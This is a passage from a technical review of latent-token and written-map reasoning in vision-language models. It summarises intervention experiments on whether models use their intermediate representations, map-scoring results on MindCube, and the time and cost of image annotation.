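With the region masked, accuracy was 75% with oracle latents and 59% to 61% with uninformative tokens. The design that made no use of its tokens on ordinary crops can therefore use them when they hold information missing from the input. Viveiros and colleagues attribute the shortfall from 79% to the detail lost when the crop is reduced to a few averaged vectors. Masking is only a diagnostic, because no model can generate tokens about a region it can't see.

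The rotation task is closer to real use, since the input contains everything needed to work out the answer. The model scored 33% with its own latent tokens, compared with 34% for the model trained with dummy tokens and 25% for guessing. So the first model had learned to depend on its latent tokens without learning to produce useful ones.

If whether a model uses the helper image's tokens depends on what the image shows, that may also explain why the scaffolding encoder of Kang and colleagues gained more on FrozenLake than on the nine perception and reasoning benchmarks. A FrozenLake heatmap contains the result of planning the model would otherwise have to do, whereas a crop leaves most of the work to the model.

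### Bypass and collapse

A model that bypasses its tokens answers no better when it receives perfect ones. A model whose tokens have collapsed generates nearly the same vectors whatever the input, so they would be of little use even to a model that uses them. LanteRn shows both faults on VisCoT, but only collapse on the rotation task.

To measure collapse, Viveiros and colleagues compared the tokens generated for each of 300 VisCoT questions with the oracle latents for all 300. Depending on the model, the matching oracle latents were the closest in 0.3% to 3.3% of cases (chance is 0.3%) and among the ten closest in 5.7% to 10% (chance is 3.3%). The generated tokens were almost always closer to tokens generated for an unrelated question than to their matching oracle latents.

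The cosine similarity between tokens generated for different questions averaged between 0.82 and 0.98. For the oracle latents it was 0.22 to 0.60, except in Monet, whose oracle latents were also nearly alike (0.96). Generated tokens also grew more alike from one position to the next, partly because errors in early tokens feed into later ones.

Li and colleagues saw the same pattern in LVR, Monet and Mirage. Tokens at the same position were very similar across different images, questions and even tasks, while the hidden states for ordinary text stayed distinct. Within a single example, LVR's tokens became nearly uniform from the second position and Monet's from the fifth.

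They also wrote 30 multiple-choice questions about the image regions that Monet had been asked about, and gave it only its latent tokens from the original question, without the image. Monet did worse than guessing from the question text, whereas it scored 76.7% with the image. This is weak evidence that the tokens contain no visual information, because Monet was not trained to answer without an image and may have failed partly for that reason.

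Highly similar tokens can still carry information, because vectors that share one large component have a cosine near 1 even if they differ in small, informative ways. In *Rethinking Latent Visual Reasoning*, averaged latent vectors from different BLINK tasks had a mean cosine of 0.99, yet a linear probe identified which task a vector came from 99.9% of the time. The wording of the question may be enough to identify the task, so this result shows that the tokens vary with the input but not that they encode the picture.

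### Contents, markers and format

In *Beyond Visual Memory*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked whether the gain in accuracy comes from the vectors in a latent span or from the markers around them. They tested ILVR, Monet and their own model, MVH, each at two stages of training.

MVH is designed to make the contents of the supervised hidden states as likely as possible to affect the answer. Its targets combine ten averages, one over the whole helper image and nine over parts of it, with ten vectors for the places most relevant to the question. After reinforcement learning, MVH averaged 69.7% on four benchmarks, compared with 67.6% for Monet and 66.9% for ordinary fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. Its tokens also varied more across examples, with an average similarity of 0.68, compared with 0.96 to 0.97 for ILVR and Monet.

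Even so, replacing the tokens' contents with zeros, random vectors or one fixed set of vectors changed average accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points in any of the six versions. MVH therefore bypasses its tokens even though they have not collapsed, which shows that making tokens more varied is not enough to make a model use them.

In another test, Guo and colleagues blanked the image and inserted the tokens the model had generated from the original image. In one version of MVH, accuracy was 84.5% with the image, 22.8% without it and 27.6% with only the tokens. The tokens recovered about 8% of the accuracy lost by blanking the image, though the researchers caution that few examples were suitable for this test.

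They also inserted real tokens from one example into another, including pairs that shared an image but had different questions. The model gave the answer belonging to the inserted tokens in 5.3% to 12.7% of cases. This is below the 25% expected from guessing, but a model that ignored the tokens and usually answered its own question correctly would also fall below 25%. A better baseline is how often the model gives that same answer with its original tokens.

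The boundary markers mattered much more. Guo and colleagues retested the questions that a model answered correctly with its latent span and incorrectly without it, this time keeping only the two markers. In most versions of MVH and ILVR, the model still answered 78% to 100% of these questions correctly. The percentages cover only those questions, which were few in some versions, and they don't apply to Monet after reinforcement learning.

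Overwriting the markers with zeros lowered accuracy by 58.5 points in MVH and 65.1 in ILVR after the first stage of training. It lowered accuracy by 37.8 points in MVH after reinforcement learning, and by two points or less in the later version of ILVR and in both versions of Monet. With the markers zeroed, the two first-stage models opened one latent span after another without stopping in nearly all runs on V\*. The markers control when the model enters and leaves latent mode, and without them it cannot finish its answer, so the large drops need not mean that the markers hold the visual evidence.

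The span may help by changing how the model attends to the image. MVH and ILVR concentrated their attention on fewer image tokens while generating latent tokens than while writing the answer. Directly imposing that attention pattern affected the results, but it was not reliably better than equally concentrated attention at random locations. Shrestha and colleagues had similarly found that, for HINT and SCR, random regions raised accuracy on VQA-CPv2 as much as human-selected ones.

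### Describing the picture in words

If a model doesn't use its latent tokens, it might do better if it described the helper image in text instead. Li and colleagues tried this with Monet's training data. They had a vision-language model describe what each crop or annotation showed, then trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to write such descriptions as part of its reasoning. They call the result CapImagine.

The paper reports that CapImagine leads Monet by 4.0 points on HRBench-8K and 4.9 on MME-RealWorld-Lite, but its results table shows leads of 2.7 points (70.7% against 68.0%) and 7.9 points (54.8% against 46.9%). Guo and colleagues measured Monet at 51.2% on MME-RealWorld-Lite, which would reduce CapImagine's lead there to 3.6 points.

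Much of the gain did not come from the descriptions. Li and colleagues had also removed flawed questions from the data, cutting it from about 125,000 examples to 17,000. In one comparison, they kept the filtered data but replaced each description with a single placeholder token.

| Training | V\* (%) | HRBench-8K (%) | MME-RealWorld-Lite (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monet, full data | 83.3 | 68.0 | 46.9 |
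| Monet, filtered data | 79.6 | 67.9 | Not reported |
| Placeholder, full data | 82.7 | 69.3 | 46.1 |
| Placeholder, filtered data | 82.7 | 69.8 | 53.5 |
| Descriptions, filtered data (CapImagine) | 85.9 | 70.7 | 54.8 |

The descriptions added 3.2 points on V\* and about one point on the other two benchmarks. On MME-RealWorld-Lite, filtering the data accounts for most of the improvement. Latent tokens still compare unfavourably, since a model trained with an empty placeholder beat Monet on the same filtered data.

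CapImagine's answers clearly depend on its text. When another language model rewrote the descriptions to lead to a wrong conclusion, accuracy on V\* fell from 85.9% to 22.5%. However, these descriptions were deliberately misleading, whereas the vectors put into Monet were neutral. Neutral text would probably have lowered CapImagine's accuracy less, because the model could still use the image. The two results therefore don't measure how much more a model depends on text than on latent tokens.

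### Visual labels for the model's own tokens

*Rethinking Latent Visual Reasoning* traces the problem to LVR's second training stage, reinforcement learning. In this stage, the model generates its own tokens, but the visual labels no longer apply and the reward covers only the text. No loss at any point in training specifies what these self-generated tokens should contain.

The paper's remedy, ReaLVR, adds a visual loss to the second stage. The model generates eight latent tokens, and the loss compares each token z_t with p⁺, the average vector of the relevant image region, and with similar averages p⁻ from other examples:

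`g_t = sim(z_t, p⁺) − max sim(z_t, p⁻)`

`L = Σ_t w_t · max(0, 0.5 − g_t)`

Here sim is cosine similarity. The loss is zero once every token's similarity to the right region exceeds its similarity to the most similar wrong one by at least 0.5. Collapsed tokens cannot achieve this, because one fixed vector cannot be close to the right region in every picture. The weight w_t is larger at positions that the correct answer attends to more than the model's own wrong answers do. Gradients flow back through all of token generation.

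On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, ReaLVR averaged 63.7% over five benchmarks, compared with 62.9% for ILVR, the best of the other latent methods, and 60.4% for LVR after ordinary reinforcement learning. ReaLVR's lead over LVR was smaller on Qwen3-VL, at 0.6 points with 8 billion parameters and 1.1 points with 30 billion.

The largest model tested has 235 billion parameters, while most of the evidence in this field comes from much smaller models. On three benchmarks, ReaLVR scored 1.2 to 1.9 points above the original model and 0.6 to 1.2 points above LVR without reinforcement learning. The comparison did not include ordinary reinforcement learning at this size, so the visual loss may not account for the whole gain. The paper's image-edit and attention tests used the 7-billion-parameter model, so they don't show how much the largest model depends on its supervised hidden states.

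To measure how much the answer depends on the latent tokens, the experimenters replaced the ones it attends to most and recorded the probability of the correct answer. Replacing all eight tokens lowered this probability from 0.70 to 0.59 in ReaLVR, a drop of 11 percentage points, compared with 4 in LVR.

A second test creates the conflict described in the mug example. The experimenters took pairs of pictures that differed in one detail, such as an object's colour, where the same question had a different answer for each picture. They then gave the model one picture along with the tokens from the other.

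| Source of the eight tokens | Rise in the other picture's answer, LVR (points) | Rise in the other picture's answer, ReaLVR (points) |
|---|---|---|
| The other picture of the pair | 5.8 | 46.8 |
| An unrelated picture | −0.3 | 0.2 |

The rise is measured against a control in which the experimenters put the model's own tokens back. It is strong evidence that ReaLVR uses the tokens' content, because disruption alone would not favour one particular answer, and the unrelated tokens had almost no effect. It also means that a wrong token can override what the picture shows.

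Nonetheless, ReaLVR usually doesn't need its tokens. Removing all of them lowered its accuracy by an average of 3.0 points on four benchmarks, and using two instead of eight lowered it by 0.3. Without them, the model evidently gets most of the same information from the picture.

Another test checked whether the models would revise an answer. Each model answered a question about a picture, then answered the same question about an edited version in the same conversation. When the edit changed the correct answer, ReaLVR was right both times in 68% to 73% of pairs, depending on the kind of edit. LVR was right both times in only 5% to 7%, mostly because it repeated its first answer. A model trained on the same examples without latent tokens reached 49% to 54%, so the latent tokens appear to have made LVR much less responsive to the change.

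Benchmark accuracy barely reflects such differences. One set of comparisons varied how the visual loss weighted positions and whether it used mismatched regions. From the simplest version to the full one, average accuracy rose from 61.5% to 63.6%, while the share of pairs with both answers correct rose from 22.4% to 59.2%. None of the ablations trained the model on the wrong regions, so they can't show how much of the accuracy gain depends on labelling the right ones.

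The tokens also remain hard for a person to read. Decoding 376 of them with the model's own vocabulary produced an opening angle bracket every time, probably because the end marker begins with one.

### Making the answer go through the tokens

ReaLVR labels the tokens, but the model can still answer from the picture. *CALR* (Wei, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) goes further by training the model to answer from the tokens. Its experiments use written maths problems rather than pictures of scenes. The helper image is a worked solution rendered as a page of text, which the model compresses into 32 latent tokens.

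The experimenters began with two earlier systems for the same task. RoT produces continuous vectors, and DLR chooses from a finite set of codes. The table shows the percentage of 300 problems answered correctly when they changed what the answering step received.

| Change | RoT | DLR | CALR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0 | 53.0 | 64.3 |
| Tokens from another problem | 42.0 | 53.0 | 1.4 |
| Random vectors | 1.0 | 52.0 | 1.7 |
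| Tokens removed | 1.0 | 51.0 | 0.8 |
| Question hidden | 2.0 | 1.0 | 61.9 |

Swapping RoT's tokens for those from any other problem does not reduce its accuracy, and 98% of its individual answers stay the same. An experiment that only removed the tokens would make the answers appear to depend on them completely. RoT needs tokens like those it was trained on in those positions, much as some versions of MVH and ILVR need their markers.

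DLR shows the opposite combination. A decoder recovered 53% of the correct solution's intermediate steps from its codes, compared with 13% when the experimenters scored the same text against another problem. The codes are therefore partly readable and partly correct, but someone inspecting the decoded steps would be reading reasoning that had almost no influence on the answer.

CALR trains its tokens through two frozen networks. One must produce the answer and the solution from the tokens alone, and the other, a text-recognition decoder, must turn the tokens back into the written solution. During this stage, the model can lower the first network's answer loss only by putting the necessary information into the tokens, as in a concept bottleneck. In the most accurate version, the final answering step also receives the question, but training often hides it so that this step learns to rely on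 the tokens.

On all 1,319 test problems, CALR scored 63.8%, compared with 37.8% for RoT with the same number of tokens. Removing the frozen network's supervision from the last training stage lowered CALR's score to 56.3%. CALR's decoded tokens contained 74% of the steps in the right solution and 7% of the steps in another problem's solution, so they satisfy the tests for decodability and, to a fair degree, agreement.

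Wei and colleagues also ran a version of the edit test that Somov and colleagues proposed for written checklists. CALR generates its tokens in four blocks. They replaced the second block with one from a problem that had the same final answer but a different intermediate quantity, then let the model generate the last two. They had calculated beforehand the answer that the original problem's remaining operations would produce from the new quantity. The model gave that answer in 75% of cases in one set of 120 problems and 80% in another. This result would be hard to explain unless later tokens use the quantity encoded in earlier ones.

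CALR's answers depend on its tokens much more than ReaLVR's do, but its accuracy remains well below that of written reasoning. The same base model scored 81.2% when trained to write out its solution in words. Most of CALR's errors arise in generating the tokens. The frozen reader answered 96.7% of problems correctly when given tokens made from the correct solution, compared with 62.5% when given tokens that CALR generated from the question. LanteRn showed a similar gap on shape rotation, though the tokens it generated were far less useful than CALR's.

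Maths problems also suit this method because a worked solution records everything needed for the answer, and a decoder can turn it back into text that a person can check. Applying the method to photographs would require hiding the photograph from the answering network during training. The tokens would then have to carry every visual detail the question might require, and anything they left out would lower accuracy, as missing concepts do in a bottleneck.

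ReaLVR partly restores the answer's dependence on the hidden states for questions about images. Changing its tokens can change the answer in a predictable direction, but the model scores only a few points lower without them, and a person still cannot read what they contain. CALR's tokens are readable and its answers depend on them almost entirely, so a hidden state can have both properties. However, CALR's results are for written solutions and don't establish that the same would be true for scenes.

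## Training models to write a map of the scene before answering

A vision-language model can be trained to list the objects in a scene with their positions on a grid, and sometimes the direction each one faces, before it answers a question. Anyone can read this map because it is written as text, whereas reading CALR's tokens takes a trained decoder. The photographs usually stay in the model's input while it answers, so it can still answer without using the map.

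*Spatial Mental Modeling from Limited Views* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduces MindCube, a benchmark of questions about scenes shown to the model from only a few sides. One scene has a white jar with four objects around it, and each of four photographs shows the jar in front of a different object. The question asks what is to the left of the jar from the viewpoint of image 4. The correct map uses a 10 by 10 grid, with each position written as the column from the left, then the row from the top.

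```
white jar         (5, 5)
floral bed sheet  (5, 8)
white headboard   (2, 5)
clothes rack      (5, 2)
table with cups   (8, 5)

image 1: camera at (5, 6), facing up
image 2: camera at (4, 5), facing right
image 3: camera at (5, 4), facing down
image 4: camera at (6, 5), facing left
```

A reader first compares the map with the photographs. On the map, the fourth camera is just to the right of the jar and faces left, so image 4 should show the jar in front of the headboard. Likewise, image 1 should show the jar in front of the clothes rack.

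The next check uses only the map. Someone facing the left edge of the grid has the bottom edge on their left, and the object in that direction is the bed sheet, which is the correct answer. If a model writes this map but answers "clothes rack", it either made a mistake in working from the map or didn't use it.

### What fine-tuning on maps did to accuracy

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL on 10,000 questions and tested it on 1,050 others. Five people averaged 94.6% on the test questions. A set of rules turned annotators' notes about each scene into the map labels.

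They scored the maps in two ways. Similarity compares the direction between each pair of objects (up, down, left or right, whichever axis has the larger difference) and the direction each object faces:

`similarity = 0.7 · (share of pair directions right) + 0.3 · (share of facings right)`

The other score is the share of maps in which the direction between every pair of objects is correct. For both scores, the experimenter may rotate the whole map before scoring it, since a map of objects has no fixed north.

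A misleading map can still have a high similarity score. Suppose a model swaps the bed sheet and the clothes rack, which makes the layout a mirror image. After the best rotation, 7 of the 10 pairs still have the right direction, but anyone using the map would give the wrong answer about the jar.

| What the model writes before the answer | Accuracy (%) | Map similarity (%) | Fully correct maps (%) |
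|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 52.67 | – | – |
| Map of objects and viewpoints | 52.48 | 61.28 | 13.90 |
| Map of objects | 54.29 | 78.18 | 45.52 |
| Reasoning | 55.43 | – | – |
| Map of objects, then reasoning | 57.81 | 74.18 | 35.33 |
| The same, after reinforcement learning | 61.33 | 73.36 | 35.33 |

With 1,050 questions, each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.5 points. The 5-point gain from writing a map and then reasoning is probably real, but chance could explain both the 1.6-point gain from the map alone and the 2.4 points that the map adds to reasoning.

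Reinforcement learning raised accuracy by another 3.5 percentage points without improving the maps. The model received 5 reward points for a correct answer and 1 for a valid format, but none for an accurate map. A model that wrote only reasoning reached 59.1% after reinforcement learning, so most of the gain over plain fine-tuning didn't require a map. The map-writing model's accuracy rose to 69.2% on scenes arranged around a central object, like the jar, but was 29.5% when the camera turned on the spot, below the 34.5% of the model trained on answers alone.

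The original questions describe the photographs as front, left, back and right views. When Wang and colleagues removed those words, the advantage of map then reasoning over answers alone shrank from 5.1 points to 1.2, with best accuracies during training of 54.0% and 52.8%. This suggests that the map helped partly by organising information that the question gave in words.

### Better maps with worse answers

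The model that wrote only a map before answering got 45.5% of its maps fully correct, compared with 35.3% for the model that also reasoned, but it answered the questions less accurately. Wang and colleagues found that the map-only model learned the layouts quickly and then stopped improving at answering the questions. They suggest that having to reason made the other model build a less exact but more useful representation.

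A simpler explanation is that the model still has to reason from a correct map to the answer. For the question about the jar, it has to locate the camera on the map, determine which way the camera faces, and find what is to the camera's left. The map-only model must do this without writing any steps, and it can use the photographs instead if that is easier.

In the paper's printed outputs for the jar scene, four fine-tuned models all placed the five objects correctly, but only one answered the question correctly. That model also wrote the viewpoints, then answered directly, choosing the bed sheet. The model that wrote only the objects chose the clothes rack, and both models that reasoned after writing the map chose the table with cups.

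Those two also contradicted their own maps. Their reasoning put the jar in front of the clothes rack in image 2 and in front of the headboard in image 4. These photographs face opposite ways, so the clothes rack and the headboard would have to be on opposite sides of the jar, but the maps put the table opposite the headboard. After reinforcement learning, a model's reasoning matched its map and it answered correctly. One scene can't establish how common such contradictions are, and neither can the benchmark's scores, because the map and the answer are graded separately.

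### How object order inflated the map score

In the main experiments, each training map listed the objects in random order. Wang and colleagues repeated the training with a fixed spatial order, such as clockwise. The map-only model's share of fully correct maps rose from 45.5% to 89.0%, while its accuracy went from 54.3% to 54.4%.

The researchers attribute the better maps to a predictable pattern that a model can exploit without understanding the scene. Under the label rules, scenes like the jar's always have the central object at (5, 5) and the others at (5, 8), (2, 5), (5, 2) and (8, 5). The prompt names the objects to include, in the same order as the map in the published example. If the order matched throughout the fixed-order data, the model could copy the names into the same five positions without looking at the photographs.

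A high agreement score may therefore reflect regularities in how the labels were made. Withholding the photographs and scoring the maps again would help check this, because any accuracy above chance would then have to come from the prompt.

The fixed order did seem to help models that reasoned. Models that wrote a map and then reasoned scored 60.8% with the fixed order and 57.8% with random order. After reinforcement learning, they scored 70.7% and 61.3%. If the order of the names reveals the layout, a model that reasons from its map could benefit from the same shortcut. Some of the difference is also chance. The reasoning-only model writes no map, so the order shouldn't affect it, but it scored 55.4% in one set of runs and 53.5% in the other.

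### Why a true map didn't help the untrained model

Before fine-tuning, the 3-billion-parameter model answered 37.8% of the questions correctly from the photographs. When Wang and colleagues added the true map, with objects and viewpoints, accuracy fell to 32.0%, about what guessing would give. The map contained what the model needed to answer, so the model must have had difficulty using it.

One likely reason is that the model had to answer without reasoning first. When it could reason, it scored 41.4% with the true map and 40.5% without it, so the map no longer hurt accuracy but still added only 0.9 points. Fine-tuning with the map also made little difference. In a separate experiment, a model that was fine-tuned with the true map in its input and answered directly reached 49.0%, compared with 46.4% before fine-tuning.

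The map may also have distracted the model. It came with a long description of the grid and its directions, and a small model may handle such a prompt badly regardless of the coordinates. Giving the model a map of a different scene would separate the effect of the format from that of the content. If accuracy fell by the same amount as with the original map, the format would explain the drop, but if it fell further, the model must have been using some of the original map's content.

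*Theory of Space* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that stronger models reached about 95% when given the true map. Its tasks take place in simulated rooms, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the contrast suggests that the drop to 32.0% reflects the weakness of a small model rather than a general problem with maps.

### Maps in metres with written calculations

A coarse grid can show that a backpack is left of a table, but not how far away it is. In *Map2Thought*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use separate vision tools to find the objects in a video, reconstruct the scene in 3D and record each object's position and size in metres. A 7-billion-parameter model receives this map along with the video and writes out a calculation before it answers.

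For the distance between two objects, it subtracts half of each object's size from the distance between their centres, separately along each axis:

`gap = max(0, |c₁ − c₂| − (s₁ + s₂))`

Here c₁ and c₂ are the centres, and s₁ and s₂ are half the sizes. In the paper's example, the centres of a backpack and a table are 1.89, 3.04 and 0.27 metres apart along the three axes, and the half-sizes add up to 1.40, 3.05 and 0.73. The objects overlap along the last two axes, so the distance between them is the 0.49-metre gap along the first.

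A reader can check every step of this calculation, but the model's final answer of 0.7 metres differs from the calculated result by 0.21 metres. The model treats the result as a rough estimate and adjusts it using the video, and the written steps don't explain the adjustment.

The table shows scores on VSI-Bench, a set of questions about videos of indoor scenes, after training on a quarter of the available data.

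| Map | Written calculation | Average | Distance | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 54.0 | 41.7 | 47.4 |
| Coarse grid | No | 49.7 | 19.4 | 46.4 |
| In metres | No | 54.0 | 41.9 | 45.9 |
| In metres | Yes | 58.8 | 53.0 | 70.9 |
| True map in metres | Yes | 73.7 | 81.3 | 86.1 |

As in MindCube, the map helped little until the model also wrote down how to use it. In the last row, replacing the estimated map with the true one raised the average by 15 points. This is good evidence that the model's answers depend on the map, and it shows that errors in the estimated map account for many of the wrong answers.

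Those errors matter more when the model without a map has enough training data. With all the data, the two models were nearly tied at 61.0 and 60.9. The model with the map scored higher on distance (55.0 against 49.4) but lower on direction (69.8 against 80.5), which Gao and colleagues attribute mainly to imperfect maps. NS-VQA had the same weakness.

### Rewards for accurate maps

The reinforcement learning in MindCube rewarded only the format and the answer. *OmniView-Space* (2026) adds a reward for the map itself. Its 4-billion-parameter model draws the scene from the position the question asks about. For a question about what is to the right of a chair from the chair's own viewpoint, the chair goes at the origin, facing up the map. The system then turns the written coordinates into a picture and returns it to the model, which reasons and answers. The reward is

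`R = R_answer + λ·R_format + g·(α·R_objects + β·R_cameras)`

R_objects and R_cameras measure how closely the map matches one that 3D reconstruction tools made from the same photographs. The gate g is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

On the 1,050 MindCube questions, answer accuracy was 65.7% with the map reward and 63.6% without it. This 2-point gain is close to the noise, but a second benchmark showed a similar gain, from 29.1% to 31.6%, which makes chance a less likely explanation. The reward also improved the maps. Their accuracy rose from 39.4% to 52.9% during training with the reward and grew more slowly without it.

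The gate keeps the model from earning reward for good maps while neglecting the answers. However, the model earns no reward for accuracy in maps that accompany wrong answers, which are the maps a person would most want to inspect.

Deng, Zhang and Qi (2026), in *Active Exploring like a Pigeon*, also reward the reasoning that follows the map. Their 3-billion-parameter model requests photographs one at a time and updates its map after each. As it reasons, it restates its spatial claims as short pieces of Python. For the jar, one such claim would be

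`bed_sheet in white_jar.left(view=v4)`

A program checks each claim against the model's map, and the reward is the share of claims that are true of the map. If the map swaps the bed sheet and the clothes rack, this correct claim fails and the false one about the clothes rack passes. The check measures only whether the reasoning is consistent with the map, so a separate reward is based on comparing the map with the true one. As in OmniView-Space, these rewards count only when the answer is right.

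The full method reached 80.5% accuracy, compared with 67.2% after fine-tuning alone. Removing the code reward lowered accuracy by 10.2 points, and removing the map reward lowered it by 7.8. The models trained without one of the rewards more often produced invalid outputs, such as "None" in place of an answer option, so some of this loss has little to do with spatial reasoning.

In the paper's formal description, the answering step receives the map, the question and a text description of how the viewpoints relate, but not the photographs. If the software follows that description, the model can answer without using the map only by guessing from the text.

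Deng and colleagues also found that the model answered 712 of 803 questions correctly (89%) when every position in its map was right, and 133 of 247 (54%) when at least one was wrong. They take the 54% as a sign that the model tolerates imprecise coordinates. This is plausible, since moving an object by one square often leaves it on the same side of everything else, and many questions don't involve the misplaced object. But harder scenes could cause errors in both the map and the answer, so the 35-point difference doesn't measure how much the answers depend on the map.

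Of the 205 wrong answers, 114 came with a position error in the map that a reader could find by comparing it with the photographs. In the other 91, the positions were right, so the fault was in an object's or camera's direction or in a later step.

### Scores on MindCube

The table compares the trained models with two large proprietary ones on the 1,050 questions. "Rotation" questions use views from a camera that turns on the spot, and "Among" questions use scenes arranged around a central object.

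| Model | All (%) | Rotation (%) | Among (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues, 3 billion parameters | 80.5 | 85.0 | 81.0 |
| OmniView-Space with outside tools, 4 billion | 71.5 | 53.0 | 79.2 |
| Wang and colleagues, fixed order, 3 billion | 70.7 | 48.0 | 79.2 |
| OmniView-Space with its own maps, 4 billion | 65.7 | 48.5 | 69.2 |
| Wang and colleagues, random order, 3 billion | 61.3 | 29.5 | 69.2 |
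| GPT-5.2 | 58.4 | 95.5 | 41.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 49.0 | 54.5 | 46.0 |

The small models all trained on MindCube's training questions, so their lead over the proprietary models reflects practice on this kind of question. GPT-5.2 was almost perfect on Rotation without writing a map in any required format. Newer models have replaced both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, so these scores are weak evidence of what current models can do.

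Comparisons with MindCube also depend on which result a paper cites. Deng and colleagues use the fixed-order score of 70.7%, while *OmniView-Space* lists a MindCube model at 51.7%.

### Changing the text and watching the answer

None of these experiments edits a map the model wrote and then lets the model continue from the edited version. This test would be easier to run than the interventions on latent tokens, since the map is plain text. In the jar example, the experimenter would swap the bed sheet and the clothes rack in the written map and leave the photographs unchanged. A model that uses its map should change its answer from "bed sheet" to "clothes rack".

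An even easier check, which needs no intervention, is to compare the model's answer with the one its written map implies. A program could work out the implied answer because fixed rules generate MindCube's questions. This comparison is the first part of the test Somov and colleagues proposed for checklists. It would catch contradictions like those in the jar scene, but not cases where the model bypasses its map.

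The nearest published tests alter the model's written reasoning instead of a map, and their results conflict. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) gave SpaceR, a model trained for spatial questions, the start of a false line of reasoning that placed yellow apples at the top of the picture. SpaceR continued it and concluded that the apples were at the top, but then gave the correct answer, "bottom right", so its answer in this printed example did not depend on the written reasoning.

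*Seeing Right, Writing Wrong* (2026) describes the opposite failure. Without any interference, vision-language models wrote false statements about where things were and based their answers on them, even though a probe could still decode the true depth order from the models' hidden states. The written step made the answers worse. A person who corrected the statement might also have corrected the answer, as with Model B in the earlier shelf example.

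Two further studies edit the layout inside the model. In *CueClash* (2026), a probe could decode objects' positions from the hidden states at the words that name them, but editing those positions did not change the answers as intended. Editing the objects' depth in the image tokens did affect answers about which object was closer. The model held the layout in more than one place, and someone who decoded it at the names would have read a copy that the model did not appear to use when answering.

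*Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models* (2026) had more success with text-only language models. Swapping stored relations between two descriptions changed the models' behaviour predictably. The models stored a layout mainly as links between pairs of objects, not as positions on a common grid. If vision-language models do the same, a list of coordinates expresses their internal layout in a different form, which might help explain why a small model gains so little from being given such a list.

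## What the labels cost and how many are needed

At the wage one crowdsourcing study paid in 2017, clicking on an object costs about half a cent, and outlining everything a phrase refers to in a short video costs about five dollars. Simulator labels cost almost nothing once somebody has written the program. The total cost also depends on how many examples need labels, and there is much less evidence about that number.

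### Labels made by hand

Bearman, Russakovsky and colleagues (2015), in *What's the Point*, hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to point at objects in photographs. A worker typically took 2.4 seconds to click on the first object of a given kind and 0.9 seconds to click on each additional one. Outlines take far longer. Lin, Maire and colleagues (2014), in *Microsoft COCO*, needed over 22 hours of work per 1,000 outlines, or about 79 seconds each.

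Drawing boxes used to be slow too, because a box's corners usually lie outside the object, so workers had to guess a corner and then adjust the sides. Papadopoulos, Uijlings and colleagues (2017), in *Extreme clicking for efficient object annotation*, had workers click on the object's top, bottom, leftmost and rightmost points instead. This cut the time per box from 34.5 seconds to 7.0. The boxes overlapped expert annotations by 88% on average, about as much as two sets of expert annotations overlapped each other, and object detectors trained on either kind of box were equally accurate. The method was also fast at scale, averaging 7.4 seconds per box in *The Open Images Dataset V4* (2018).

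These times apply when the worker already knows what to look for. *Pointly-Supervised Instance Segmentation* (2021) adds the time COCO's workers spent identifying the kinds of object in each photograph and locating them.

| Label for one object | Seconds | What the time covers |
|---|---|---|
| Point | 2.4 | Finding the object and clicking |
| Box, four clicks | 7.0 | Finding the object and clicking |
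| Squiggle | 10.9 | Drawing a line on the object |
| Box, from the corners | 34.5 | Drawing (25.5) and checking (9.0) |
| Box, four clicks | 50.2 | Listing and locating the photograph's objects, then drawing |
| Outline | 79 | Tracing |
| Outline | 122.4 | Listing and locating the photograph's objects, then tracing |

A question-answering project can skip much of the listing, because the question and its answer usually name the objects that matter.

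In Bearman and colleagues' study, 7.2% of single points landed on the wrong kind of object. When workers had to point at every object, 14.8% of their clicks landed on the wrong kind, and they missed 7.9% of the objects. Many of the clicks counted as wrong were on real objects that the reference labels had left out. One missed object rarely matters for a question about where something is, but a `find` module that supplies a counter has to find every object.

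Screening workers seems to improve quality more than monitoring them. Without either, the boxes in Papadopoulos and colleagues' study overlapped the reference by 75.4%. A qualification test raised this to 85.7%, and hidden test images added 1.4 points. Only about a third of COCO's workers passed the training task for outlines. *VisImages* (2020), a dataset of charts and other visualisations, paid three cents per accepted box and required an overlap above 90%.

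Attention maps are harder to collect, and Zhang and colleagues say they are expensive partly because people disagree about which regions matter. Point labels avoid most of this problem because annotators only answer yes or no for each point. Benenson and Ferrari (2022), in *From colouring-in to pointillism*, collected 22.6 million point labels for 4,171 object classes.

### Simulators and existing annotations

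A simulator records where it places every object, so its labels are exact. FrozenLake's heatmaps follow from the rules of the game, so nobody has to draw them. But a simulator covers only what it can render, and a model may learn the simulator's quirks along with the task, as NS-VQA did when it learned to recognise shape by colour. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that they have no method for tasks where helper images are unavailable or too expensive.

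Reusing existing annotations takes almost as little work. Gao and colleagues made their training maps from three collections of scanned rooms in which the objects already had labels and 3D positions. A program picked out the objects mentioned in each question and copied their positions and sizes.

For photographs, the hard part is matching the question to the right annotation. In Zhang and colleagues' method for Visual Genome, two words match if they are identical, share a dictionary form, share a meaning in the lexical database WordNet, or appear in Visual Genome's list of aliases. So the question "What are the people doing?" with the answer "talking" can match a description of men talking.

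About 30% of the questions had no matching description, and the method switches off the auxiliary loss for those. These questions are probably not a random sample. A question that shares few words with any description may well be about something the annotators did not think worth describing, such as a small object in the background, and a network could need the most help with those questions.

### Labels made by other models

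Carion, Gustafson and colleagues (2025) measured in *SAM 3* how much labelling work models can save. The SAM 3 model outlines everything in a picture that matches a short phrase, such as "striped cat". To label new pictures, the current version of SAM 3 proposes outlines, other models check whether each outline is good and whether any object is missing, and people correct the failures. The table gives the human time per phrase for pictures of food and drink, which none of these models had trained on.

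| Division of work | All phrases (s) | Phrases with a match (s) | Phrases without a match (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People outline everything | 90 | 236 | 71 |
| People start from SAM 3's outlines | 86 | 205 | 70 |
| People check SAM 3's outlines, then correct them | 50 | 207 | 30 |
| Models check the outlines, people correct them | 23 | 152 | 6 |

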